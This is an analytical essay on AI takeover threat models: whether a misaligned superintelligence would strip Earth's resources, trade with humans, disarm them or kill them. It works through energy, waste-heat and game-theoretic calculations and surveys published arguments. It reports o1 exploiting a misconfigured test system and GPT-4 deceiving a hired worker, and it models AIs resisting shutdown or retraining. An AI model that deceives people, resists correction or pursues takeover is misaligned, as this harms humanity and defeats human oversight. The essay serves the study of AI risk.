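Suppose the agent assigns a value v to leaving the human region intact. Leaving us alone is then worth 2 + v to it, and burning everything is worth 4, so it prefers to leave us alone only if v is greater than 2, and has no preference if v is exactly 2. To hold back in this small universe, it would have to value leaving our region intact at least as much as everything it could achieve without using it.

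We can model Tipler's point that space is vast by adding a third region, the asteroids, with four bits that nobody cares about. The agent can burn those to flip all four of its zeros, so our bits are of no use to it. But if its own region has eight zeros, it gets 6 without our bits and 8 with them, so they are again worth 2. With a million zeros and half a million asteroid bits, it gets 750,000 without our bits and 750,002 with them. More space makes our bits worthless only if the agent runs out of uses for energy before it runs out of other fuel.

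Caring about the human region may not be enough to protect it either. Suppose the region reads 1010 and the people there like it that way. An agent that values each 1 there three times as much as a 1 in its own region will change it to 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent either consumes a region or remakes it to suit itself. This is true of agents that count 1s, but in the general model an agent could also most prefer the human region exactly as it is, or as humans would have made it, though such an agent would be difficult to build.

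### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model knows the exact outcome of every strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this makes it more or less omniscient, and they present the theorems as showing what a powerful agent would do if it could find a way to do it.

The more an agent already has, the less risk it should accept to take our share. Suppose trying to burn the human bits carries a probability p of leaving the agent with nothing. With four zeros and no asteroids, it compares 4 × (1 − p) with 2, so it tries whenever p is below one half. With a million zeros and half a million asteroid bits, it tries only if p is below about 1 in 375,000. So Kornetzke's argument about risk holds, even though the Earth never becomes worthless.

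The model also doesn't represent other agents as such. Humans are part of the state of a region, and their resistance counts only if the agent can predict how it will turn out. If a fight would use up more resources than it wins, there is no "cheap lunch" in our region and the theorems don't apply. The theorems therefore can't show that Tipler is wrong, but they mean he can't rely only on more energy being available elsewhere. He has to argue that stripping the Earth in addition to everything else would use up more resources than the agent gained.

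Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is hard to argue, because humans already get a surplus from the Earth with much cruder technology. That is good evidence about an agent that nobody can resist, and much weaker evidence about one that would have to fight for every mine. (An agent of the second kind might also prefer to trade.)

They also call the division into independent regions unrealistic. It can make the model overstate the danger to the Earth, because utility is a sum over regions and so the model excludes an agent that cares how they fit together, such as one that wants to do in space only what people on Earth approve of. It can also make the model understate the danger, because the agent's actions in one region can affect another only by changing the agent's stock of resources. A real agent could darken the Earth without touching it by building a swarm around the Sun.

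### What the Earth has to offer

How much would an agent give up by leaving us our sunlight? The Earth's share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as its orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

where r is the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometers, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometers. That is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

The swarm would lose this little light only if its gap followed the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun about four times a year, and each would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Sun and the Earth. A simpler rule would be for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of the Earth's orbit, wherever the Earth was. This would leave a fixed gap along the whole orbit and let out a fraction r/d of the light, or about 4 × 10^-5, which is over 90,000 times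 as much as the moving gap would let out.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. For us to see all of it, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across, and light headed in other directions would also escape through it. A gap that followed the Earth would let out about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, and a fixed one about 0.7 percent, unless a second layer of collectors caught the light that missed the Earth. The agent could also close the swarm completely and shine lamps at the Earth. If the collectors turned a third of the sunlight into power and the lamps turned half of that into light, this would take about three billionths of the Sun's output.

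A closed swarm without lamps would kill plants, but it might not freeze the Earth, although Soares expects it to. If the collectors gave off their waste heat in all directions, about as much power would reach us as before, but as infrared. The Earth would freeze if the agent sent most of the energy to radiators that faced away from us.

Living things would supply much less energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that biomass holds around 10^8 joules of chemical energy per square meter of land. Across 1.5 × 10^14 square meters of land, that is 1.5 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 40 microseconds. Humanity would take about 24 years to use that much at its present rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts.

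The same square meter receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, so in ten days it receives as much energy as everything growing there contains. An agent with solar panels would therefore have more reason to clear a forest for the land than for the wood.

But solar panels get much less sunlight on land than in space. Ten million joules a day is an average of 116 watts per square meter. A panel in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun can get 1,361 watts around the clock, nearly 12 times as much, and one at Mercury's distance gets nearly 80 times as much. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules per kilogram. A one-square-meter panel that weighed a kilogram and was 20 percent efficient would generate that much energy in three days near the Earth. Rockets need many times the minimum, but an agent with cheap launches would still have good reason to put most of its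 new panels in space.

The Earth looks much more important as a source of rock and metal. It contains about half of the material in the four inner planets and the Moon, while the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass. Pulling the Earth apart would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, roughly a week of the Sun's output. Mercury is the better place to start, because lifting a kilogram out of it takes, on average, about an eighth as much energy as lifting one out of the Earth. But an agent that used up Mercury and still wanted metal could find a great deal more in the Earth.

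### While it is still here

All the comparisons with the Sun assume that the agent can already use the Sun, but at first it can't. An agent that runs in data centers and has no factories in space depends on the Earth for all its power.

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for the swarm gives a rough idea of how quickly this could change. After about 24 of its 55 doublings, the collectors catch as much sunlight as the whole Earth does. Suppose that an agent values energy linearly, that it is collecting R from its swarm, and that taking the Earth would add E. It should accept any risk p of losing everything for which

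(1 − p) × (R + E) > R

or p < E/(R + E). The highest risk worth taking therefore equals the Earth's share of the total.

| Stage (doublings evenly spaced) | Earth's share, and the highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| No collectors in space | Nearly 100% |
| After 24 doublings, about 14 years | About half |
| After 34 doublings, about 19 years | 0.1% |
| Finished swarm, 31 years | 0.00000005% |

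Kornetzke's argument is therefore very strong for an agent that has finished its swarm, but very weak for one that hasn't begun. The danger to the Earth is greatest at that early stage, when the agent is weakest and may be unable to take the planet.

This calculation applies to an agent that cares about its current income. A patient agent that can get into space anyway would only save time by seizing the Earth. On Ord's figures, a year saved is worth about one part in five billion of all the galaxies it could ever reach, so it shouldn't accept a higher risk than that to save a year. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual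 resources to the delay.

Greenblatt describes circumstances in which that small sacrifice would be too great. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race and unable to agree on limits, so that any that spared us would fall behind. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power in the first place, because much of what they value would be gone by the time they succeeded.

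*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about competition in which nobody sets out to kill humanity. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In region after region, farming is less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Pollution that is toxic to people doesn't harm the machines. Most humans starve, and the machines kill some who resist.

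Farmers might be outbid for their land because solar panels could draw far more energy from it than people get from the food it grows. There are roughly 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. At 116 watts per square meter and 20 percent efficiency, panels on that land would supply about 46 kilowatts, while the person it feeds runs on about 100 watts. Panels on all the world's cropland would yield about 18 times humanity's present energy use. That would be an enormous gain for an Earthbound machine economy, but it is only about a trillionth of what a finished swarm would collect.

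Critch and Tsimerman offer their story as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is. The story requires that launches stay expensive long enough for fields to still be the best place for panels, and that nobody with power cares enough about human food to protect the land.

### Waste heat

Machines could also make the Earth unlivable without taking any farmland. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, the average surface temperature rises from today's 288 K to roughly

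T = 288 K × (1 + x)^(1/4)

where x is the added heat divided by the 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The table starts from humanity's present energy use and shows how soon industry would reach each level.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Warming | Time at 1% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
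| 1% | 60 | 0.7 °C | 410 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 600 | 7 °C | 640 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54 °C | 870 years | 13 years |

The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used simple models to show that a planet like the Earth can be expected to lose its habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year. A superintelligence could expand its industry much faster than 1 percent a year.

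The heat has to come from fusion, fission, fossil fuels or power beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

Overheating gives the agent a reason to move heavy industry off the planet, where it can keep adding radiators, but it may move too late for us. Seven degrees of warming would be a disaster for farming, while a data center would only need somewhat larger coolers. One argument in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* is that climate damage from rapid industrialization matters more than a Dyson swarm. The climate damage does seem to come first, since on these figures an economy that doubled every year would ruin the climate well before it could finish a swarm, which takes 31 years.

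### Replies to "space is big"

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to the argument that space is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault had about $170 billion, so that fraction is $77, yet he won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it. He can afford the gift, but he will make it only if he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep us alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system to do so. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

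Soares makes the same point about fuel in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so it only matters whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to collect. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that we tend to die as a side effect if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

These replies defeat Tipler's argument as he states it, because the size of space by itself gives an indifferent agent no reason to leave anything behind. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* also appeared, objected to the analogy with Arnault. One noted that Arnault has given away large sums. Another put the total at around $100 million, over a million times the share that Yudkowsky has him refuse. Someone who expected him to spare a little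 for the less fortunate would therefore have been right. But Arnault gives to causes he values, so the objection shows only that slight concern can be enough for an agent to spare something, not that a superintelligence would have any such concern.

Another commenter pointed out that we would be asking only to keep what we already have. That would matter to Arnault, who presumably thinks that people own things, but not to an agent that doesn't recognize ownership.

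A physical version of this objection is more promising. It usually takes less effort to leave something alone than to take it apart. Mining the Earth's crust would require its own machines and carry its own risks, and an agent with plenty of rock elsewhere might never find it worth starting. This reasoning doesn't extend to sunlight, because an agent that builds a complete swarm blocks our light without doing anything further, and would have to make an extra effort to spare us.

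Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence will want the whole Sun. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that an agent with modest aims could satisfy them by building a successor with unlimited ones.

His main example of an AI that doesn't give up easily is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, it had to break into a computer program and retrieve a secret text, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This shows persistence, but it is weak evidence of unlimited wants, because the task had a definite end and the model gained nothing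 by going beyond it.

The argument about companies is stronger, because they do keep replacing their AIs with ones that achieve more. But customers pay for AIs that finish the work they are given, and selecting for that needn't produce an agent that always wants more energy. Also, if the first agent to gain a decisive strategic advantage were easily satisfied, it could stop anyone from building a greedier one.

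Greenblatt is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep us alive, everyone would die despite the size of space, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. In what he calls low-effort notes, he guesses that after a takeover by misaligned AIs, there is about a 25 percent chance that this expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity. His estimate is that low mainly because he expects such AIs to have at least some small motive to spare us, and space is so vast that doing so would take only a small share of their resources.

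## When it would trade with humans, use them or remove them

An agent that doesn't care about people may still need them or see them as a threat. Humans run the power stations and chip factories that every AI depends on today, and they can switch an AI off. How much this matters depends on how powerful the agent is compared with humanity, so its reasons to trade with humans, use them or remove them change as it gains power.

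### While it depends on human labor

A superintelligence that exists only as software can design chips but needs humans to make them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone for when AI would no longer depend on humans in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She considers an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build data centers. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

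The journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, and he worries as much about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. Once someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of robots. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good brains, which progress in AI would supply.

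Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra about robot hands. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so a clever enough controller can do a lot with simple hardware. Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that lasted six months would therefore be an excellent buy, though one that broke down for good after a week would be a bad one.

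Binder then uses US government records of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without new technology. But someone would have to build that economy first. If AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and factories might at first need more human workers. A superintelligence might find a shortcut, such as the tiny self-replicating machines Cotra mentions, but on Binder's figures even a very capable AI would probably need people for several years.

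An agent in this position has a strong reason to keep its workers alive. The research group AI Impacts points out that much of the knowledge behind power grids and chip factories is in engineers' heads, so an AI that killed the engineers would have to rely on skills it had never tested. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. An incomplete attack would also be dangerous for the AI. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the survivors could bomb the data centers or cut off their power.

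Suppose an agent could kill everyone now, but thinks its robots would have only a 90 percent chance of keeping it running afterward. A few years of testing would raise this to 99.9 percent. If it cares only about surviving, it should wait, unless it thinks humans are more than about 10 percent likely to shut it down first. So its need for people restrains it only if it thinks they pose less risk than replacing them too early would.

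An AI's need for human labor wouldn't protect everyone. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people. Any number under 80 million would be less than 1 percent of humanity. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work.

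These people would not have to be willing partners, because an agent can deceive or threaten workers as well as pay them. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and it told the worker it had hired that it was blind. Cotra notes that AIs could effectively take over the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

### Bargaining between near-equals

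Once an agent has a real chance of defeating humanity, but could also lose, each side has to consider what the other will do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. AIs attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

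| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects assumptions that attacking first is an advantage and that a two-sided war destroys the most.

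Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts the two sides in this game. An AI is its developer's property, and if it shares 40 percent of the developer's goals, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it for resisting does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

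The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after one destroyed the other. A legal right not to be deleted is also unreliable, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it. If an unopposed human attack is worth 5,000, humans can give a compliant AI 1,500 of that and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If the attack is worth only 3,999, no split works, because the AI needs more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, which would leave humans with less than 3,000.

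Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts give both sides reason to deliver, because otherwise whoever receives their half of the deal first would be better off giving nothing in return. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

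Their model leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more deals are needed. But if each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an agent that discounts by more than about 20 percent a year would rather attack, however long trade could continue. A chance that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. If both sides know which deal will be the last, cooperation breaks down completely, because each has reason to attack just before the other does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result needs an open-ended future, but an AI that is building robots to replace people can foresee an end to trade.

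Even in their best case, mutual attack remains stable, because each side should attack if it expects the other to. They see law as a signal that helps both sides settle on peace. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people, such as the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But neither group could replace the other with machines, as a superintelligence might replace humans.

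The weaker side might still get a settlement, because both sides can gain by dividing up what war would destroy. If the AI would win with probability p and war would destroy a share d of all resources, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. The top row below is Salib and Goldstein's example, and the other rows apply the same formula to stronger AIs.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least that humans should accept | Most that the AI should concede |
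|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 4% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The human share in the last row is small, but 0.1 percent of the Sun's output is over two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Humans could live very well on that if they could rely on keeping it. But an AI whose chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent no longer has a reason to honor the deal it made at the start. Humans who foresee this have a reason to fight while they still have an even chance.

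Salib and Goldstein would slow this shift by forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and by taking away the rights of those that break the rules. They also propose ways to keep war damaging for the AI. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. So would a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Losing that production would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. The threat works only while the AI can't disable the system, stockpile chips or build factories that humans don't know about, and a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to try.

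Contracts could also make things worse, since an AI might trade peacefully until it had gained enough power to win easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict was practically certain anyway. But that follows from their assumption that humans and AIs without rights face a prisoner's dilemma, and they concede that other models are possible. If peace was achievable without rights, granting them might only delay a war until humans were sure to lose it.

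### Comparative advantage and its limits

The law of comparative advantage is a well-known reason from economics to think that even a far stronger agent would trade with us. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

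| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time Freedonia takes to make a hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. So Sylvania should make the hotdogs. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, both countries save time.

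The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't cover a country that can take the other's land. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit a year by trading with a person, but machines using the same land and energy would produce 10. Removing the person would then gain the agent an extra 9 units a year. If the agent loses 90 units to fighting and damage in the process, it recovers them in ten years. If it loses only 0.9 units, it recovers them in about five weeks. The person is useful in both cases, but only the difficulty of removing them gives the agent a reason to hold back.

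Yudkowsky makes the same point with a historical example. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than its inhabitants' labor. He compares buying our sunlight from a superintelligence to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for the $77. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

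Solar panels on one person's share of cropland could supply 46 kilowatts, enough to run 18 of the chips in NVIDIA's Rubin data center. To an agent that is short of land for panels, a person is worth feeding only if they do more for it than those chips would. An agent with plenty of power from space would need the land less, but it would probably need the worker less too.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade fails if the agent is short of energy, because people need energy too. They are more hopeful about an agent that is short of chips. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Using its chips to direct repair robots would leave less computing time for finding primes, so it might hire people to maintain its servers in exchange for vaccine formulas. The trade could continue however clever the agent became, because there are infinitely many primes.

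That is possible, but only if the agent stays short of something that people don't use up. An agent that can build chip factories will try to end a shortage of chips, and it may then run short of energy, land or metal. Cheap robots also limit wages. If Binder's $30,000 robot lasted for two years of continuous work, its purchase price would come to about $1.70 an hour. An agent with enough robots wouldn't pay a person more than that plus the cost of power, repairs and computing. As machines improved, the total could fall below what a person needs to live on.

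Human help can even make results worse. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" for the point at which removing people from an industry would raise its output. She thinks that if AIs reached this point in everything needed to produce and run AI, human help would hinder almost any physical goal.

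### Ants, and whether cooperation pays for everyone

Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, although they could do many jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She is responding to a common reason for doubting that a superintelligence would trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, for which a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. If we could tell ants that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, we could save ourselves the trouble of killing them.

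Grace is right that the comparison with ants is misleading, because an AI could talk to us. But communication only makes a deal possible, and the stronger side must still prefer the deal to its alternatives. Grace acknowledges that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us.

Her kitchen example suggests that when our labor is worthless, we might still be able to trade by offering to stay out of the way. An agent shouldn't give us more for this than it would lose by removing us, so we would get less as the agent grew stronger.

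Others have argued that cooperation is a convergent goal. In *Ethics for Machines*, the nanotechnology researcher Josh Storrs Hall expects evolution to make machines self-interested, and thinks self-interest could then make them moral. He relies on experiments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Programs that cooperated but retaliated against cheats did well. Hall expected AIs to be more moral than people within 50 years. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent agents are drawn to ethical, cooperative behavior whatever their other goals.

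Axelrod's result depends on retaliation. Suppose a player scores 5 for cheating a cooperative partner, while mutual cooperation scores 3 each and mutual cheating scores 1 each. A player who cheats scores 5 once and then, if the partner never cooperates again, 1 in every later round. Cooperating does at least as well as cheating if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another. But if the victim can't retaliate, the cheat can score 5 in every round, and cooperating never does better. An agent might therefore treat its equals fairly and still exploit anyone who couldn't retaliate.

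*Morality as Cooperation Part I* points out that people increasingly extend moral concern to animals, which can't retaliate. This is a counterexample to the idea that only strength earns consideration, but it also shows that reciprocity doesn't explain the concern. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming remains legal and common. If AIs treated us as people treat the animals they love, it would be because they cared about us, and the benefits of cooperation alone don't guarantee that they would.

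### Humans as makers of rivals

Even if human armies posed no threat to a superintelligence, a rival superintelligence might, and Soares warns that we could build one. He argues that the first superintelligence would probably find it easier to kill us than to protect everything it owns from whatever we build next, or to watch eight billion people trying to evade its surveillance.

To build a rival, though, people need advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and specialized knowledge. An agent could close the data centers and take over the few companies that make the chips. If Lee is right that restarting the chip industry without its experts might take decades, this would give the agent a lot of time. Its lead would also grow. If its industry doubled every year, it would be about a million times larger after 20 years, while a new rival would start from almost nothing.

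This is therefore a strong argument for disarming humanity but a weaker one for killing everyone. It supports killing us only if the danger left after disarming us is greater than the danger of killing us. Suppose disarmed humans would still have a one-in-a-million chance of creating a successful rival. To an agent that values resources linearly, removing that chance is worth a millionth of everything it could ever have, which is over a thousand times what Greenblatt thinks it would lose by delaying its expansion to keep us alive, so the agent should kill us if doing so were perfectly safe.

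But killing everyone could also go wrong. A weapon might fail and provoke the survivors, another AI might treat the attack as a threat, or the agent might discover too late that it still needed people. If any of these added more than one chance in a million of disaster, it would outweigh the benefit. Nobody can estimate risks that small for an agent that doesn't exist, so the argument doesn't show which option the agent would prefer. A satiable agent that already had most of what it wanted might find both risks too small to matter much.

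Timing also counts against immediate extermination. A rival would be most dangerous while the agent was new and had only a small lead. The agent would also most need human engineers then, including the ones who could build its rival, so it would have reason to watch or recruit them before it had reason to kill them. Even if the agent only disarmed humanity, the result could still be a disaster for people. They might survive for centuries without computers, under constant surveillance and with no say over what happened to the Earth.

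### Several superintelligences

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. That may be accurate if the AIs are copies with the same goals, but different companies and countries might build superintelligences with different goals. Perhaps none of them would then have a decisive strategic advantage, and they would have reason to make agreements with each other.

Humans might hope to play rival AIs off against each other. Suppose two AIs have military strengths of 50 and 49, and humans have 2. Either AI would win with our help, so both have reason to offer us good terms. If the strengths are 50 and 40, our 2 can't change the result, and neither AI needs us. The AIs' growth would soon put us in that position. If both doubled in strength every year and we didn't grow, after five years they would have 1,600 and 1,568, and our 2 would no longer close the gap. An alliance would therefore have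 to give us something lasting while our help still mattered.

Laws might last longer than alliances. AIs that own factories and trade with each other would need rules against theft, and those rules might cover human property too. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and non-citizens can own property and enforce contracts in countries where they can't vote, and that few governments tax them enough to make those rights worthless. But Salib and Goldstein attribute this to the benefits of doing business with foreigners. Human property law protects a farmer's ownership of cattle without letting the cattle own anything, and if humans had nothing to offer, AIs could similarly write laws that protected AIs and left us out.

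An AI might still support a rule that protects the weak if it expected a newer AI to overtake it one day. This works only if the strongest AI also expects to be overtaken, since otherwise that AI gains nothing by following the rule. The AIs could also limit the rule to other AIs. They might include humans if excluding us made the rule look less trustworthy, but that depends on how they judge each other, and we have no evidence about that.

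Yudkowsky argues that a group of superintelligences that don't care about us would be no more likely than a single one to leave us our sunlight. This seems right if they can divide the Earth among themselves and enforce the division. Having several does improve the odds that at least one will care. If each of five AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting humans to survive, the chance that at least one did would be 41 percent. But developers train their systems in similar ways, so the chances wouldn't be independent. An AI that did want us to survive could bargain for us as part of its share, and the others would give up very little by agreeing. If the AIs went to war instead, they could make the Earth unlivable before they agreed on what to do with us.

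## Whether it would keep humans to study, or spare them at a small cost

An agent that no longer needed human workers or feared a human-made rival might still keep people because it found them worth studying, or because it cared about them a little. The two motives could lead to very different treatment, as they do when scientists and pet owners keep mice.

### Musk's claim

Elon Musk made the best-known argument that a superintelligence would keep humans to study when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because a superintelligence would find a world with humans much more interesting than one without them. He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than we are (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He preferred this plan to programming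 a moral code into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

He still holds this view. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese news site Huxiu translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution and keep its distance, as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In another interview, published on December 1, he suggested that a superintelligence might watch our conflicts the way researchers watch primates in the wild, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*. He also wanted to keep humans as a safeguard in case digital minds turn out to have weaknesses, but an agent might get the same protection from spare computers in a bunker.

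The chimpanzee comparison isn't very reassuring. Wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Reserves exist because other people care enough about chimpanzees to protect them. Researchers who observe a fight between two groups usually don't break it up.

Musk's plan also leaves no way to correct a mistake. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reports that Musk told employees in August that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control. If its curiosity then became harmful, nobody could make it stop.

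An agent that finds humans interesting could still treat them in several ways:

| Outcome | What the agent can still learn about humans | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Only what it can work out from what it already knows | They die |
| Archived | Whatever it can get from scans, samples and records | They die, or exist only as stored data |
| Kept under control | How people respond to conditions it chooses | They live as it decides |
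| Left free | What people do when it doesn't interfere | They run their own lives |

Musk compares humanity with no humanity, so his claim counts only against the first outcome. To support leaving people free, he would have to show that free people are more interesting than archived or captive ones, and by enough to justify what the agent gives up.

### What a model can't predict

The online essay *AI Needs Us?* tries to show this by arguing that no model of humanity could replace the original. A human life may have no description shorter than itself. (The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity.) Societies may also be chaotic and computationally irreducible, so an agent could find out what they will do only by letting them run. In an example the essay takes from the physicist Michael Berry, predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires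 allowing for the gravity of someone standing next to the table, and predicting the 56th requires allowing for every particle in the universe. A rough model of humanity might get the averages right but miss a rare invention or cultural shift.

A supporter could add that a simulation only works out the consequences of the agent's model, while real people can show the agent that the model is wrong. Human civilization is the richest known source of such surprises. On this view, even a paperclip-maker should keep us, because what it learns from us might help it against a rival from another star.

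But being hard to predict doesn't make something worth knowing. One commenter on the essay objects that computing new digits of π is also the only way to learn them, so by the same argument an agent should turn our atoms into computers. The essay's author replies that humans are more complex than π, which is true, since a short program can produce all of π's digits. But a long enough record of coin tosses has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than any human life, and nobody thinks a superintelligence should value it.

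Chaos doesn't help the argument much either. It prevents the agent from predicting what these particular people will do in the distant future. But if the agent wants to know how societies work in general, it could start simulations from accurate scans and let them diverge from the real world. Each might teach it as much as the real society would, and it could run thousands of them. Climate scientists likewise learn from simulated storms that never happened.

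The argument is stronger while the agent's simulations are still unreliable. Another commenter notes that the agent would need some real humans to calibrate the simulations, but could do without people once they worked. The essay's author doubts that the agent could get them to work, and the commenter adds that even a working simulation would have to be checked against the original. That would justify keeping some people for comparison, but not leaving everyone free.

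### What an interested agent might do to us

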